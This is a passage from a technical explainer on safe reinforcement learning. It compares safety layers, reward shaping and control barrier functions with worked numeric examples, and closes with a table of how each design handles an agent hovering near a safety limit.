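They report that their agent never broke a limit during training and learned faster than it did without the layer, while reward shaping, which adds penalties for undesired states, failed to prevent violations. With reward shaping, an agent has to enter undesired states several times before it learns to avoid them. The comparison therefore shows an advantage during training, but doesn't establish that the final policy keeps a larger margin. The policy could even become less cautious, because it never experiences the consequences of the actions that the layer corrects. If someone later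 removed the layer, the agent might drive into the wall.

### Slowing the approach

A control barrier function limits how fast the agent can use up its margin. Let h be the margin. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes. Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, unrelated to the α in IP3O. A common choice is α(h) = kh for some positive constant k. With k at 1 per second, a robot with a margin of 1 m can approach at up to 1 m per second, but at 10 cm it can approach at only 10 cm per second.

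The margin after t seconds is then at least h(0)·exp(−kt), where h(0) is the starting margin. A robot that starts 1 m from the limit and approaches as fast as it can still has 5 cm after three seconds and 0.7 cm after five. In this idealised case it keeps getting closer but never reaches the limit. If it starts at the limit, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so it can stay there but not cross it. A barrier function therefore prevents a fast approach but permits hovering. If the robot ends up past the limit, the condition also forces it back. At 30 cm past, it has to retreat at 30 cm per second or more.

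A smaller k keeps the robot away from the limit for longer, but it also lets the robot end up further past the limit when the controller doesn't account for a steady disturbance. With k at 0.2, the same robot would still have 37 cm after five seconds, which might be enough for a short job. If wheel slip then pushes it towards the wall at a steady 5 cm per second, and the task drives it towards the wall as fast as the barrier allows, it comes to rest where the retreat required by the barrier cancels the slip. This is 5 cm past the limit when k is 1, and 25 cm past it when k is 0.2. Replacing h with h − δ prevents the violation if δ is at least the speed of the slip divided by k.

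Designers can enforce the condition as a safety layer does, by making the smallest necessary correction to the agent's action. A safety layer lets the agent use up its whole margin in one step, whereas a barrier with k = 1 and half-second steps lets it use at most half. The controller needs to know how actions affect the margin, and *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* counts barrier functions among the methods that require a model of the system. Designers could also penalize the agent for breaking the condition during training, which would discourage fast approaches but still let it stand at the limit without penalty.

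The table sets each design against the three kinds of hovering, assuming that the task pulls the agent towards the limit.

| Design | Staying just inside the limit | Repeated near misses | Using up the cost budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened limit | Moves to δ | Rare if δ is well above the errors | A lower budget leaves a reserve, which the best policy keeps |
| Larger binary penalty | Continues without noise; margin grows with noise | Become rarer as the penalty grows | No budget to use |
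| Penalty that begins early (IP3O) | Prevented only if the penalty applies to distance | Small violations can continue within the budget | Stops somewhat below the budget |
| Boundary-to-Region | Depends on the recorded trajectories | Can continue within the budget | Usually stops below it, unless high rewards require high costs |
| Safety layer | Continues at the limit | Prevented if predictions are accurate and the agent can stop in time | No budget; the limit applies at every step |
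| Control barrier function | Delayed, then permitted | Prevented if the model is accurate; a steady disturbance can cause them | No budget; the limit applies at every moment |
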